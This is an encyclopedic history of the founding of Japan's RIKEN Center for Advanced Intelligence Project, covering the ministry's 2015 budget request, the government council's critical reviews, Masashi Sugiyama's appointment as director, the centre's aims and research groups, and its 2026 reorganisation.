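# The Founding of the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project

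## The government programme and its first review in 2015

The RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP) is a Japanese state research centre for artificial intelligence (AI). It opened on 14 April 2016 as part of RIKEN, a large state-funded institute for the natural sciences founded in 1917. Its researchers study the mathematics behind machine learning, apply AI to other sciences and to problems such as disaster prevention, and examine the ethical and legal questions it raises. The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) funds the centre, which it planned in 2015 as the main part of a ten-year research programme.

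The programme came before the Center, and its first outside reviewers were highly critical of it. They agreed that the state should fund AI research of this kind but doubted that MEXT had a workable plan.

### From request to budget

Japan's fiscal year 2016 (FY2016) ran from 1 April 2016 to 31 March 2017. A ministry that wants a new project includes it in the budget request it files the summer before. If it is a research project, the ministry's own advisers evaluate it first. If the total cost to the state will be about 30 billion yen or more, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body, evaluates it as well. Under the procedure CSTI's evaluation committee described in *On the Advance Evaluation of Nationally Important Research and Development* (2015), a small panel of experts questions the ministry behind closed doors, the committee turns the panel's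 findings into a draft, and the full council decides in December, around the time the cabinet settles its draft budget. CSTI then publishes its decision, sends it to the minister and asks for changes to the plan and the spending.

In September 2015 the committee still listed the total cost of MEXT's project as undecided. The cost was almost certain to exceed the threshold, since MEXT wanted 10 billion yen for the first year alone and planned to run the project for ten years, from FY2016 to FY2025.

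In August 2015, a committee of twenty MEXT advisers led by Genshiro Kitagawa had already judged that the ministry should actively pursue the project, according to the evaluation form in MEXT's *AIP: Integrated Project on AI, Big Data, IoT and Cybersecurity* (2015). This approval was weak evidence that the plan was good, because the form listed the first year's cost as "under adjustment" and the committee included a deputy head of RIKEN's computational science institute and a fellow of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which funds research at universities. RIKEN and JST were the two bodies that stood to receive the money.

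### What MEXT proposed

The programme's full English name was the Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform Project, or AIP project. It covered four technologies: AI, the analysis of very large data sets ("big data"), the Internet of Things (IoT, meaning machines and everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) and cybersecurity. In October 2015, MEXT explained to CSTI's panel how these fitted together. The aim was to get new value out of big data, which required better AI to analyse the data and better sensors to collect more of it. In later slides, MEXT described cybersecurity as protection for the whole process. Researchers would combine the results into an "integrated platform" for people in medicine, materials science and other fields.

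In the project's outline of 15 September 2015, MEXT planned to give 9 billion yen of the first year's money to a new research centre at RIKEN and 1 billion yen to JST for grants to 100 projects by researchers with original ideas in information science.

The shared initials have caused some confusion ever since, because "AIP" can mean either the whole programme, including university grants, or only the centre at RIKEN. In that September outline, the planned centre had no name of its own, and MEXT called it the "AIP Center", after the project. The centre later received a formal Japanese name that means roughly "research centre for the integration of innovative intelligence", but officials kept calling it the "AIP Center". Its English name, Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, uses the same initials but changes the words they stand for.

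The ministry (MEXT) also told the panel that by FY2025 the centre should have produced three new core technologies superior to existing AI such as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), three discoveries of Nobel Prize class, and results in use in ten fields of application. Outside experts would count the first two. The measure for the third was the number of businesses that had grown out of licences on the centre's patents. These targets are odd for basic research, because nobody can schedule Nobel-class discoveries and reviewers can't use a tenth-year total to judge progress in the third year.

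MEXT, the education ministry, justified its involvement partly by comparing Japanese and American spending in its slides of 20 October 2015. The slides put the Japanese state's yearly spending on AI and related work at 8.5 to 9.5 billion yen, against at least 30 billion in the United States. By these figures, MEXT's request would have more than doubled the Japanese state's spending. The gap between companies looked far larger, with about 305 billion yen at Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC together and 5,590 billion at six American firms. However, the American figure covers the firms' whole research budget, while the Japanese one covers only information technology.

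### Three ministries, three institutes

Other ministries also supported AI research. The economy ministry (METI) had opened the Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) in 2015 at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). According to MEXT's slides, AIRC's budget for that year was 0.8 billion yen, less than a tenth of what MEXT wanted for the new centre. The communications ministry (MIC) had the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which had long experience in speech recognition and machine translation.

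MEXT proposed to split the work by stage and by subject. RIKEN would do basic research, and MEXT would also supply large computers and train people. AIST would carry results into applied research, standards and practical use. NICT would keep to language, networks and the study of how the brain handles information. The ministries would share a steering committee, a symposium and a web portal.

Officials at the other two ministries supported this, at least in the statements that MEXT gathered for the panel. One METI office wrote that it hoped MEXT would take on the many basic questions that METI and AIST could not. Managers at several companies said much the same. At one large electronics maker, research that would take more than ten years to pay off got no budget. MEXT chose these statements to defend its own request, so they are not neutral, but the point about time horizons is plausible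 and the reviewers never disputed it.

### The review of September to December 2015

At the first hearing, on 15 September, CSTI's evaluation committee (2015) noted that the platform's content, purpose, timetable and use of money were unclear. It also noted that MEXT had not shown who would run the research or who would judge it, and that nothing tied the centre to the JST grants.

A panel of thirteen then took over, chaired by Toshiaki Shirai of the instrument maker Yokogawa Electric. Two of its members, Kazuo Kyuma and Yuko Harayama, also sat on CSTI. Five more members came from business (NEC, NTT, NTT Data, Fujitsu's laboratories and the firm Intrinsics), four from universities and one from the newspaper *Nikkei*. The panel met on 20 October and 9 November.

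Some of their questions were very basic. According to MEXT's slides of 9 November 2015, they asked whether "platform" meant software or an organisation, and why a project centred on basic research had to integrate four technologies. They also asked what the project would have achieved after three, five and ten years. MEXT replied that it would set concrete targets later, in talks with the other ministries, a steering committee and industry.

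CSTI gave its verdict on 18 December, and the first half was favourable. It held that the state should lead and fund this work (CSTI, 2015). Germany, the United States and China had all begun national efforts to bring information technology into manufacturing. Japan was good at components but weaker at designing whole systems, and it was short of trained people. CSTI also expected public research to encourage companies to do more of their own.

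The second half of the review was much more critical. CSTI found the plan insufficient in many respects and asked for a proper development strategy with an honest account of where Japan stood, a choice of fields to concentrate on, targets for three, five and ten years, a budget for each field and a division of labour among the ministries. MEXT still had to define the platform. CSTI also wanted researchers to establish scientifically what deep learning could and could not do, a more modest and more testable goal than surpassing it.

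CSTI complained about missing detail, but it also disagreed with MEXT on substance. MEXT argued for public money on the grounds that companies would not fund research with a horizon of 10 to 15 years. CSTI accepted that horizon but also wanted a steady flow of results for industry. It rejected the usual order, in which basic research comes first and applications follow, and wanted companies to take part from the start. It is hard for one centre with one budget to do long-range research and also produce steady results. Nearly half the panel's members came from business, which may explain some of the pressure, though the companies that MEXT had interviewed were asking the state for the long-range work that they could not afford.

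CSTI thought the choice of a director would decide most of this, and told MEXT to find one as fast as possible. It made four demands that could not wait even for that:

1. Define the director's role, responsibility, powers and supporting staff.
2. Work out how the centre would secure good researchers.
3. Make the cooperation of the three ministries effective, with a leader over their joint work and a common site for the new centre and AIRC.
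4. Bring industry in from the beginning, with concrete arrangements for working together.

It also decided to review the project again once the organisation and strategy were clear, and before full spending began. The secretariat's draft of 9 November, *Points for Evaluation and Direction of the Summary* (2015), was stronger, saying that the second review would decide whether the plan needed to be changed, suspended or cancelled. The final version left out that wording. A threat to stop the project would have fitted poorly with CSTI's statement that Japan could not delay even for a moment, and it would hardly have helped to recruit a director.

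### What the ministry got

The FY2016 budget gave the programme about 5.4 billion yen, a little over half the request, but more than half of this money was for JST grants that were already running. MEXT's May 2016 slides break the budget down as follows (in millions of yen; the parts add up to one million more than the total because of rounding).

| | Requested for FY2016 | Granted for FY2016 |
|---|---|---|
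| Centre at RIKEN | 9,000 | 1,450 |
| New JST grants | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| JST grants already running | – | 2,849 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,448 |

New money therefore came to 2.6 billion yen, about a quarter of the request. The cut fell entirely on the centre, which got less than a sixth of what MEXT had asked for, while the new university grants received slightly more than requested. It is uncertain how much of this was due to CSTI, which had asked MEXT to reflect the review in its spending but never proposed a figure.

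Later budgets did not make up the shortfall from the original request. The centre's budget doubled to 2,950 million yen in FY2017 and then levelled off, reaching 3,249 million in FY2020, according to the Council for Science and Technology's *Interim Evaluation of Research and Development Projects in Information Science and Technology* (2020). Over its first five years the centre received about 13.8 billion yen, roughly what the original request would have given it in a year and a half.

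The programme also became less integrated. By 2020, according to the same evaluation, the centre dealt mainly with AI, while JST supported big data, the IoT and cybersecurity through its grants, by then called "AIP Network Lab". The reviewers who had asked why basic research needed all four technologies in one place had raised a reasonable question.

### The Strategy Council and the second review

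Prime Minister Shinzo Abe responded to the demand for a leader over the three ministries on 12 April 2016, two days before the centre opened, by announcing an Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council (the Strategy Council). It was to work across the ministries and set research goals and a roadmap for industry within the fiscal year. The council first met on 18 April, according to MEXT's *Outline of Progress on Three-Ministry Cooperation*. Yuichiro Anzai, president of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, chaired it, and Kyuma joined as adviser. The Cabinet Office's *On the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council* (2017) lists the other members, who came from the business federation Keidanren, the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and five state research and funding agencies, including RIKEN, AIST, NICT and JST.

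Below the Strategy Council were two smaller councils. According to the Strategy Council, the heads of the three ministries' AI centres agreed on joint research in one of them. The other dealt with industry and had task forces on the roadmap, training, data and start-ups. The roadmap appeared on time, in the Strategy Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy*, on 31 March 2017. The division of subjects among the centres also stayed largely the same. In *The Challenge of the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project* (2017), Masashi Sugiyama, the machine-learning researcher who became the centre's director, described it much as MEXT had two years before, with AIRC leaning towards industrial uses, NICT towards language and the brain, and his own centre towards mathematical basics.

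CSTI was less sure that anyone was in charge. Its committee opened the second review on 5 April 2016, once MEXT had a director in mind, and members complained at that meeting that the three ministries were discussing organisation instead of strategy. In its decision of 15 September, CSTI (2016) gave credit for the director and his support staff, and for an initial choice of research problems (help with difficult surgery, inspection of ageing infrastructure and forecasting of extreme weather). It also gave credit for a more clearly defined platform, which turned out to be software consisting of databases with tools for analysis and display. But there was still no overall development strategy, and CSTI still could not tell what "integration" meant. It found the Strategy Council's powers poorly defined, and suggested that the council set the national strategy and leave each centre's director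 to plan the research.

By then FY2016 was almost half over and the centre was five months old. Research had barely begun, so CSTI could still call this a review before full spending, but stopping the project was no longer realistic. CSTI scheduled a follow-up for FY2017 to check what MEXT had done about both sets of criticisms.

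## Opening the centre and appointing Masashi Sugiyama

When CSTI told MEXT in December 2015 to find a director as fast as possible, MEXT had not yet explained how it would choose one. The reviewers had asked in November, and MEXT replied that it wanted someone who knew many fields of information science, followed developments abroad and could lead the whole centre firmly enough to make it visible internationally. MEXT did not mention a selection committee or procedure, and it repeated the answer word for word in a later set of slides.

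MEXT had found someone for the job by 5 April 2016, when CSTI's evaluation committee opened its second review. The search therefore took less than four months. Neither MEXT nor RIKEN appears to have published an account of the search, so it is unclear who made the final choice and whether anyone else turned the job down.

### From April to July 2016

RIKEN announced the centre on 13 April 2016, the day before it opened. The press release is hard to trace, but part of a news report about it survives on Hatena Bookmark, a Japanese link-sharing service. According to that report, RIKEN would set up the centre on 14 April as the core of the AIP project. Masashi Sugiyama, a professor at the University of Tokyo, was director-designate (*naitei*), meaning that he had been chosen but his appointment had not yet taken effect.

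RIKEN legally established the centre on 14 April, and its partners have used that founding date since. Fujitsu (2017), for example, gave it in a summary of a joint press release with RIKEN. On that day, however, the centre had little more than a budget and an administrative office. It had no premises of its own, and its director had not started.

Sugiyama was still director-designate when he appeared before CSTI's review panel on 27 May, according to that meeting's minutes, and at the panel's next meeting on 21 June. He attended CSTI's evaluation committee as director on 27 July, according to its minutes. RIKEN's centenary history dates his arrival to July, under a cross-appointment that let him keep his chair in Tokyo. He therefore formally started between 1 and 27 July, but the exact day isn't in any of these records.

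This date fits Sugiyama's August 2017 column, in which he wrote that nearly a year had passed since he took the post. If he had started in April 2016, it would have been well over a year.

Sugiyama was appointed director in July, though some accounts say April. The dates are easy to confuse because the centre was established in April and RIKEN named him when it announced the centre. RIKEN AIP's official biography of Sugiyama gives only the year.

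Nobody publicly explained the three-month delay. Paperwork is a plausible cause, because an official told the panel in June that RIKEN was still negotiating the terms of cross-appointments with universities, according to the minutes of 21 June. Sugiyama was already doing much of the job. He presented the research plans in May and joined the June meeting by Skype from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where he was looking for researchers to hire. The MEXT official at the meeting called this recruiting the director's most important duty. It is less clear who could formally use the director's powers before July.

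### Sugiyama's career up to 2016

Sugiyama was 41 and worked on the theory of machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. He had spent most of his career at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, where he earned his doctorate in 2001 and became an associate professor in 2003. He did research at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin in 2003 and 2004 and at the University of Edinburgh in 2006. He moved to the University of Tokyo as a professor in October 2014, a year and a half before RIKEN appointed him.

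The short CV that MEXT gave the panel on 27 May listed about 150 journal papers in English, about 130 conference papers and nine books by Sugiyama. Two other items probably mattered more for the job. He was the first Asian to serve as programme chair and general chair of Neural Information Processing Systems (then called NIPS), which MEXT described as the largest international conference in machine learning. A programme chair oversees the selection of papers and gets to know a large part of the field, which is useful to someone who has to hire from it. He had also done joint or commissioned research with more than 30 companies, which helped MEXT with reviewers who wanted industry involved from the start.

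Sugiyama's applied work included research with Fraunhofer on controlling a computer by brain waves, and with NICT and the Kyoto research institute ATR on controlling the movements of humanoid robots. He and MEXT showed both to the panel in May.

Sugiyama only partly matched the description MEXT had given in November 2015. He clearly had the international standing, but MEXT had asked for someone well versed in many fields of information science, and he specialised in one of the programme's four technologies. His CV also did not show that he had ever run a large organisation, while MEXT had been planning for a centre of about 280 people. Choosing him made it likely that the centre would concentrate on machine learning, as it later did. He was still director, and still a professor in Tokyo, in October 2026.

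### Density ratio estimation

One research theme on Sugiyama's slides was density ratio estimation, for which he had won a young scientists' prize from the education minister in 2014. It deals with a common weakness of machine learning, which arises when a program learns from one group of people or things and then has to work on another with a different make-up.

Suppose a hospital trains a program to diagnose a disease, using records of mostly young patients. Doctors will use the program mostly on old patients, and it makes more mistakes with them than with young ones.

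| | Share of training data | Share of users | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Old patients | 20% | 60% | 3 | 20% |

If the hospital tests the program on patients like those in its records, it finds an average error of 8%:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 4% + 4% = 8%

The users will experience a much higher one:

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 2% + 12% = 14%

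The density ratio is a group's share among the users divided by its share in the training data. For young patients this is 40/80, or 0.5, and for old patients 60/20, or 3. If the hospital counts each young patient in its records as half a patient and each old one as three, it gets the right answer from the old records:

0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 2% + 12% = 14%

This works because the training share cancels out. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives 0.4, the share of young patients among the users. The hospital can apply the same weights during training, so that errors on old patients count for more. It needs only the new patients' ages, not their diagnoses. That saves a lot of money, because a doctor has to make each diagnosis, whereas the ages are already on file.

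With two age groups, the ratio is a simple division. Real records contain many measurements for each patient, and no two patients are quite alike. Sugiyama and his colleagues developed methods that estimate the ratio directly, instead of estimating how common each combination of measurements is in each population and then dividing. When one estimate is divided by another, a small error in the denominator can greatly change the result. For example, if a type of patient makes up 1% of the training data but the estimate is 0.5%, the weight doubles.

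The method assumes that the program's error rates, 5% for young patients and 20% for old ones, are the same in both populations. If old patients among the users have a different form of the disease, the weights will not correct for that. They are also useless if the records contain no old patients. Weighting also makes the result less certain, because it depends heavily on a few people. By a standard rule of thumb, 100 patients weighted this way give an estimate only about as precise as 50 unweighted ones would.

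At the June meeting, Sugiyama also described methods for training a program on inexpensive data when all the labelled examples are of one kind. For example, a hospital might have records of people known to have a disease and many unchecked records, but no list of people known to be healthy. He told the panel that, in theory, a program could learn from such records almost as well as from a full set of labelled examples of both kinds.

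### What the director could decide

MEXT replied on 27 May to the demands CSTI had made in December. It wrote that RIKEN's rules gave Sugiyama, as head of a centre, "large" powers and responsibility over an independent budget, staff and management. It added that it was building up a team to support him, with Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University as special adviser, and that an administrative office had existed since 14 April.

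The panel asked what "large" meant. MEXT answered at the meeting of 21 June with a list, which it left open at the end. The director could:

- draw up the research plan and choose the research topics;
- make cooperation agreements with other institutions, in Japan and abroad;
- carry out evaluations of the research;
- recommend research managers and hire research staff.

The budget was missing from this list, although MEXT had put it first in May. When a panel member asked who would distribute the money, an official explained that the state set the total and paid it as a subsidy, and the director divided it among teams and purchases. The director therefore had real control over spending, but less than "independent budget" suggests, and could not undo the deep cut to the centre's first budget.

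He could hire researchers but only recommend people for management posts, so someone else at RIKEN presumably had the final say on those appointments.

It also remained unclear how free he was to set the centre's direction. In November 2015 MEXT had planned a steering committee for the programme that would set basic policy, including the main research themes, and approve the plans of the bodies doing the work. RIKEN's president and the centre's director would be responsible for the centre's work under MEXT's instructions. MEXT said then that the committee's discussions would settle the director's exact powers. In May it referred to RIKEN's existing rules instead, and in June it credited the director with drawing up the research plan without saying whether the committee still had to approve it. This uncertainty would have mattered mainly if Sugiyama and the ministry had disagreed.

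MEXT also said little about how much time he would spend at the centre. As a cross-appointed director, he had a second employer, with students and a laboratory at the university. The advantage was that, at 41, he did not have to give up a secure chair for a ten-year project that reviewers had criticised. But CSTI had asked for a strong leader, and MEXT's answers in May and June covered what he was allowed to do without stating how many days a week he would work at the centre.

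### Kanade and the support staff

Kanade was the best-known name in MEXT's reply. He was 71 and a pioneer of computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. He had received his doctorate from Kyoto University in 1974, had been a professor at Carnegie Mellon since 1985 and had run its Robotics Institute from 1992 to 2001. He therefore had the management experience that Sugiyama's CV lacked, as well as decades of contacts in the United States.

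Despite his reputation, Kanade had only a small role at the centre. Under the terms MEXT set out in June, the special adviser gave advice when the director asked for it. He had no say over money or appointments and could not overrule Sugiyama. This protected the director's independence, but it also made Kanade's value to the centre depend on how often Sugiyama consulted him. MEXT did not mention any fixed duties or working hours.

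A deputy director would assist Sugiyama and stand in for him if he could not work. In June, MEXT did not name the deputy but described him as a fellow at a telecommunications company's basic research laboratory with deep knowledge of machine learning. The description fits Naonori Ueda of NTT, who became deputy director in 2016. A coordinator would handle relations with industry, international cooperation and social questions, and MEXT intended to give this post to the chief strategy officer of a start-up. The administrative office handled planning, budget management, events and publicity.

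### The reviewers' response

In a draft of 21 June, CSTI's secretariat acknowledged that the centre now had a director-designate but found that MEXT had still not adequately addressed the criticisms made in December, because it had no vision of the future and no roadmap on which to base a plan. The secretariat proposed asking again for proper support for the director and for conditions that would let him use strong powers. It hoped that he would set an ambitious goal and take a new direction. After MEXT's officials had left the room, the panel's chair remarked that the project had not moved on much since December, though he acknowledged that the day's answers had brought some progress.

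This criticism was a little harsh on Sugiyama, who would not take office until July and could hardly have produced a ten-year strategy by then. It was fairer as a criticism of MEXT. The reviewers had expected a director to supply the plan that the ministry lacked. MEXT had found a respected scientist and given him helpers, but it had also told the panel that the Strategy Council was still working out the vision for the future. When the panel asked who would be responsible for the research strategy, MEXT cited the leadership of the Strategy Council's chair rather than Sugiyama.

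## The original mission and research groups

MEXT and Sugiyama each wrote a list of five aims for RIKEN AIP, which has no single founding mission statement. MEXT gave its list to CSTI's panel in May 2016, six weeks after the centre opened, and Sugiyama's appeared in his August 2017 column.

| | MEXT, May 2016 | Sugiyama, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic technology | Develop new AI technology modelled on the principles of human thought | Explain how deep learning works and develop next-generation technology on new principles |
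| Science | Use AI and big data to make great advances in several sciences | Strengthen fields where Japan is competitive, such as regenerative medicine, new materials and manufacturing |
| Practical use | Help bring AI into use in many areas that create social and economic value | Help solve Japan's problems in health care, disaster prevention and infrastructure |
| Society | Deal with ethical and social problems as AI spreads | Analyse AI's effects on society, including the collection and sharing of data, laws and ethics, and the ethics of AI research |
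| Training | Train data scientists, cybersecurity specialists and others | Train AI researchers and data scientists, with companies, universities and partners in other countries |

The centre's April 2026 brochure, RIKEN AIP's *RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project*, gives a much shorter statement: "Innovative Artificial Intelligence platform technology, for today, tomorrow, and future society." This slogan dates from the centre's tenth year and contains no aim that anyone could check. The word "platform" is also misleading, because "platform technology" here translates *kiban gijutsu*, which the centre elsewhere calls "fundamental technology". It is unrelated to the integrated platform that confused CSTI's reviewers.

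MEXT's list is better described as the original, because it is older and MEXT was paying for the centre, but the centre used Sugiyama's list. An older version of RIKEN AIP's *About AIP*, which stayed on the website until at least July 2025, gives Sugiyama's list in English. Sugiyama showed MEXT's advisers nearly the same five points in February 2024.

### How the five aims changed

The aim for basic technology changed most. MEXT wanted AI modelled on human thought, while Sugiyama, the center's director, wanted to find out why deep learning works and then go beyond it. In May 2016, MEXT's overview mentioned human thought, but its next slide already called for research on the principles of AI based on mathematics. By 2017 only the mathematical aim remained, which fit Sugiyama's goals.

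In its December 2015 recommendations, CSTI asked about the limits of deep learning and wanted the project to draw on Japan's strength in brain and cognitive science. Sugiyama put deep learning at the top of his list and left the brain out. The centre still opened two neuroscience teams in November 2016, one of which lasted until March 2026, according to RIKEN AIP's *Organization*.

Sugiyama made the aims for science and practical use more specific by naming fields in which Japan was already strong and problems that it urgently had to solve. This partly met CSTI's demand that MEXT concentrate its resources. He dropped MEXT's reference to economic value and a plan from the May 2016 slides to set world standards for how scientists collect and structure their data.

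Sugiyama wrote that the centre would analyse AI's effects on society, where MEXT had written that it would deal with them. The difference in wording means little, since RIKEN's centenary history has a third version of the five points, otherwise close to Sugiyama's, in which the centre still "deals with" these problems. Analysis is, however, a more realistic aim for a research centre, which cannot pass laws.

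The training aim no longer included cybersecurity, and Sugiyama did not explain why. The centre did set up a team for the security of AI itself, which studies, for example, how an attacker can fool an AI system with a doctored image. This differs from cybersecurity work, which mostly involves keeping intruders out of computers and networks.

### The bet on theory and limited data

In its May 2016 slides, MEXT rejected the idea that Japan was a lap behind Europe and America in AI. It compared AI research to climbing a mountain, and argued that Japan would find it hard to overtake Western researchers by following their route and should take a different one to the top. The slide had the label "Big & Deep", presumably for big data and deep learning.

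The Japanese approach was to rely on mathematical theory and on methods that learn from limited data. The slides proposed accurate learning from data that are sparse, incomplete or have very many variables. They also proposed programs that learn from a stream of data in real time, choose and adjust their own learning methods, and identify the data most worth collecting.

The centre had good reasons to work on theory. Deep learning usually needed many examples labelled with the right answers, and these were scarce in many of the centre's chosen fields. Few bridges collapse, extreme floods are rare, and only a doctor can label a medical scan. Theory is also cheap compared with huge computers, which mattered because the centre's first budget was so small.

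In September 2016 CSTI objected that a different route was not necessarily a better one, and told MEXT to say exactly what the alternative was and why it was better. Companies later got around the shortage of labelled examples in another way, by training very large models on unlabelled text and images and then adapting them to tasks for which they had only a few examples. In March 2024 MEXT's Information Committee, which advises the ministry, wrote that American companies were at the centre of AI development and that many critics considered Japan "a lap behind", a phrase MEXT had rejected eight years earlier.

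As a plan for building the leading AI systems, then, the bet failed. It did much better as a plan for research. Sugiyama (2026), in *RIKEN AIP Center: Ten Years in Review and Future Direction*, compared the number of papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences:

| | All of Japan, 2015 | RIKEN AIP alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) | 8 | 46 |
| ICML | 9 | 29 |
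| ICLR | 1 | 29 |

The comparison overstates the centre's achievement, because these conferences accepted many times more papers in 2025 than in 2015. Even so, one centre with a modest budget published several times as many papers at them as all of Japan had before it opened.

The bet also depended on the other two state institutes, AIRC and NICT. In his 2017 column, Sugiyama gave AIRC the job of building AI that is compatible with human intelligence, an aim close to the one that had disappeared from his own centre's list. According to MEXT's *Progress on the Response to CSTI's Interim Evaluation of the AIP Project* (2022), the government's AI strategy of April 2022 still divided the work among the three institutes and assigned conversation systems based on large amounts of data to NICT. The work closest to today's chatbots was therefore mainly NICT's job, although RIKEN AIP also had language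 researchers.

### The three research groups

Sugiyama divided the centre into a Generic Technology Research Group, which he led, a Goal-Oriented Technology Research Group under Naonori Ueda, and an Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group under Koiti Hasida. In 2018 the groups had 21, 24 and 7 teams respectively.

In September 2016, CSTI distinguished generic research, which makes as few assumptions as possible so that the results are useful in many fields, from goal-oriented research, which specialises in one field to get the best performance there. CSTI did not mention a group for AI in society. The centre did not set up that group until January 2017, although it had opened a team on ethics in September 2016.

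**Generic technology.** This group's short-term goal was to explain in theory why deep learning works. According to RIKEN's centenary history, this would let people judge which problems deep learning suited. A 2025 result on parity problems is an example of such an explanation. In these problems, a program is given a row of zeros and ones and has to say whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. It must learn from examples which positions count. This is hard because a partly correct guess about the positions does no better than chance, so the program gets no sign that it is getting closer.

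Sugiyama reported in 2026 that Kim and Taiji Suzuki had proved that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn these problems efficiently if its training makes it write out intermediate steps. Suppose the digits that matter are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The transformer can work out that the first pair has an odd sum and the second pair an even sum, then combine these results to find that the total is odd. Each step is easy to learn, but it is hard to learn to solve the whole problem at once. This helps explain why language models often do better when they reason step by step.

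The **goal-oriented technology** group's plans included inspecting ageing bridges. Inspectors tap concrete with a hammer and listen for hollow spots, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. In May 2016 MEXT proposed sending self-flying drones and using video and the sound of tapping to find weak points automatically. Ten years later, RIKEN AIP still listed bridge inspection among the problems one of its teams was trying to solve.

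The group had more success in medicine. It helped develop a system that checks ultrasound scans of unborn babies' hearts, so that inexperienced doctors can make accurate diagnoses. Japanese regulators approved it as a medical device, and Fujitsu put it on the market in 2025. Ueda, in reviewing the group's work in 2026, also listed approval for an AI system used in bowel examinations.

**AI in society.** This group planned to study, among other things, who is liable when a fully self-driving car has an accident. By 2026 its legal researchers had moved on to AI agents that act on a person's behalf. Hasida's review of the group (2026) describes three arrangements they considered. The agent could be treated as a mere tool, so that the user bears any loss. The user could pay to insure it. Or the agent could have limited legal personality and its own assets, and pay for the damage itself. Even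 with insurance, it may be hard to tell after a loss whether the user gave poor instructions or the agent misunderstood good ones.

### Ethics, privacy, fairness and accountability

The founding texts briefly discuss AI's effects on society. In May 2016 MEXT proposed developing AI technology that takes account of privacy, accountability, fairness, discrimination and security, which was a task for engineers. Separately, it proposed that scholars in the humanities and social sciences examine the ethical, legal and social issues that arise as AI spreads.

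Sugiyama's 2017 list covers the second task better than the first. It includes collecting and sharing data, the institutions and ethics that would make AI acceptable to society, and the ethics of AI research, but does not name fairness or accountability. RIKEN's centenary history adds the privacy of personal data and what kind of AI people could use without worry.

All of these were research topics. None of the lists included ethical rules for the centre's own projects or mentioned the risk that people might lose control of advanced AI.

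Research on fairness shows how the engineering side developed. One common definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires a program's predictions to have the same distribution in each group of people, such as men and women. This usually makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. According to Hasida's review, Kazuto Fukuchi and Jun Sakuma worked out which methods predict best under this condition. Their work can't establish whether demographic parity is the right definition for, say, a court or a bank, so that question also needs lawyers and philosophers.

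### CSTI's verdict of September 2016

CSTI's second review, of 15 September 2016, was more favorable than its first, and called the project an important national task of very high significance. CSTI's main complaint was still that the project lacked a research strategy.

CSTI wanted topics and milestones for the short, medium and long term, and it wanted MEXT to revise them as technology and industry changed. Where possible, researchers were to produce results within six months to two or three years, then improve them with feedback from companies. For each social problem, MEXT was to state in figures what was already possible and what the project should achieve. For bridges, for example, the figure could be the share of dangerous defects that software finds. Such targets and deadlines suit goal-oriented research but are much harder to set for mathematical proofs.

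CSTI repeated its request for scientific proof of deep learning's limits and possibilities. MEXT had promised technology that would surpass deep learning, which would be hard to show without knowing those limits. CSTI welcomed the plan to learn from small amounts of data, but wanted specific research topics soon.

The reviewers also asked for AI that can explain its results. Their reason was as much commercial as ethical, since a company has to answer for the reliability and safety of the products it sells. The request was sensible in 2016, and the results of large neural networks are still difficult to explain.

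Finally, CSTI asked MEXT to explain the purpose of "integration", which it still found unclear, and to describe what the combined technologies would look like. Sugiyama's 2017 list of aims no longer included integration, which made the question less important but did not answer it.

In 2022, CSTI followed up on its demand for short-, medium- and long-term goals. MEXT pointed to a roadmap that the centre had presented in October 2019, more than three years after the second review.

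### The interim evaluation of 2022

In its interim evaluation of March 2022, CSTI examined how MEXT had evaluated the centre in 2020, when the ministry's advisers decided that it should continue, rather than the research itself. CSTI found their procedure and criteria appropriate, and accepted that MEXT had responded to the earlier criticisms. Its only reservation in the main text was that it was somewhat unclear whether MEXT had applied each criterion objectively.

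The reviewers' individual comments were more critical. In an appendix to its draft, CSTI (2022) recorded that they accepted the quality of individual projects but wanted evidence that the centre was starting world-leading trends. They asked how Japan, as a latecomer, could lead when the United States and China were ahead. They also thought that MEXT had to explain why these particular topics needed this particular kind of support, and could not justify the centre merely by citing government documents that called AI important.

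This was much the same complaint as in 2015 and 2016, except that the reviewers now had five years of results. They had a point, because a list of good papers does not show that a strategy is working. But their own test was vague, and nobody had agreed on how to measure a world-leading trend.

MEXT's advisers discussed possible indicators for the centre in May 2022. Suggestions included counting published software, press releases, YouTube views and conference sessions devoted to the centre's technology. One commenter warned against adding indicators for their own sake. MEXT decided to work out first what the centre contributed to the national AI strategy. The most likely answer was "trusted AI", a goal the centre could share with AIRC and NICT. Reliability had been a small part of the founding plans, but it became one of the main arguments for the centre.

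### The reorganisation of 2026

The ten-year programme ended in March 2026, and in April the centre replaced its three founding groups. RIKEN AIP's current *About AIP* describes the new ones:

- The Mathematical Intelligence Group, under Sugiyama, studies the mathematical foundations of machine learning to make AI more reliable, easier to interpret and safer.
- The Domain Intelligence Group, under Ueda, combines AI with specialist knowledge, above all in the sciences.
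- The Physical Intelligence Group, under Tatsuya Harada, works on AI that acts in the real world, for example in robots.

In May 2026 Sugiyama told MEXT's Information Committee that ten years of research had shown the need for work in these three areas. He argued that robots would have to take over some work because Japan is ageing and short of labour, and that the country should build on its strengths in the physical world. He also criticised the enthusiasm for generative AI in science, because a model can make accurate predictions that contradict known scientific laws. He wanted researchers to build those laws into the models.

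The first two groups largely continue the old generic and goal-oriented groups, but robotics had only a small place in the founding plans, mainly in surgery and drones. Training remains an aim, though AI in society no longer has its own group.

Three of that group's six teams survived. The table is based on Hasida's review, RIKEN AIP's list of closed teams and RIKEN's current list.

| Team in the AI in Society group | From April 2026 |
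|---|---|
| AI Security and Privacy | Physical Intelligence Group |
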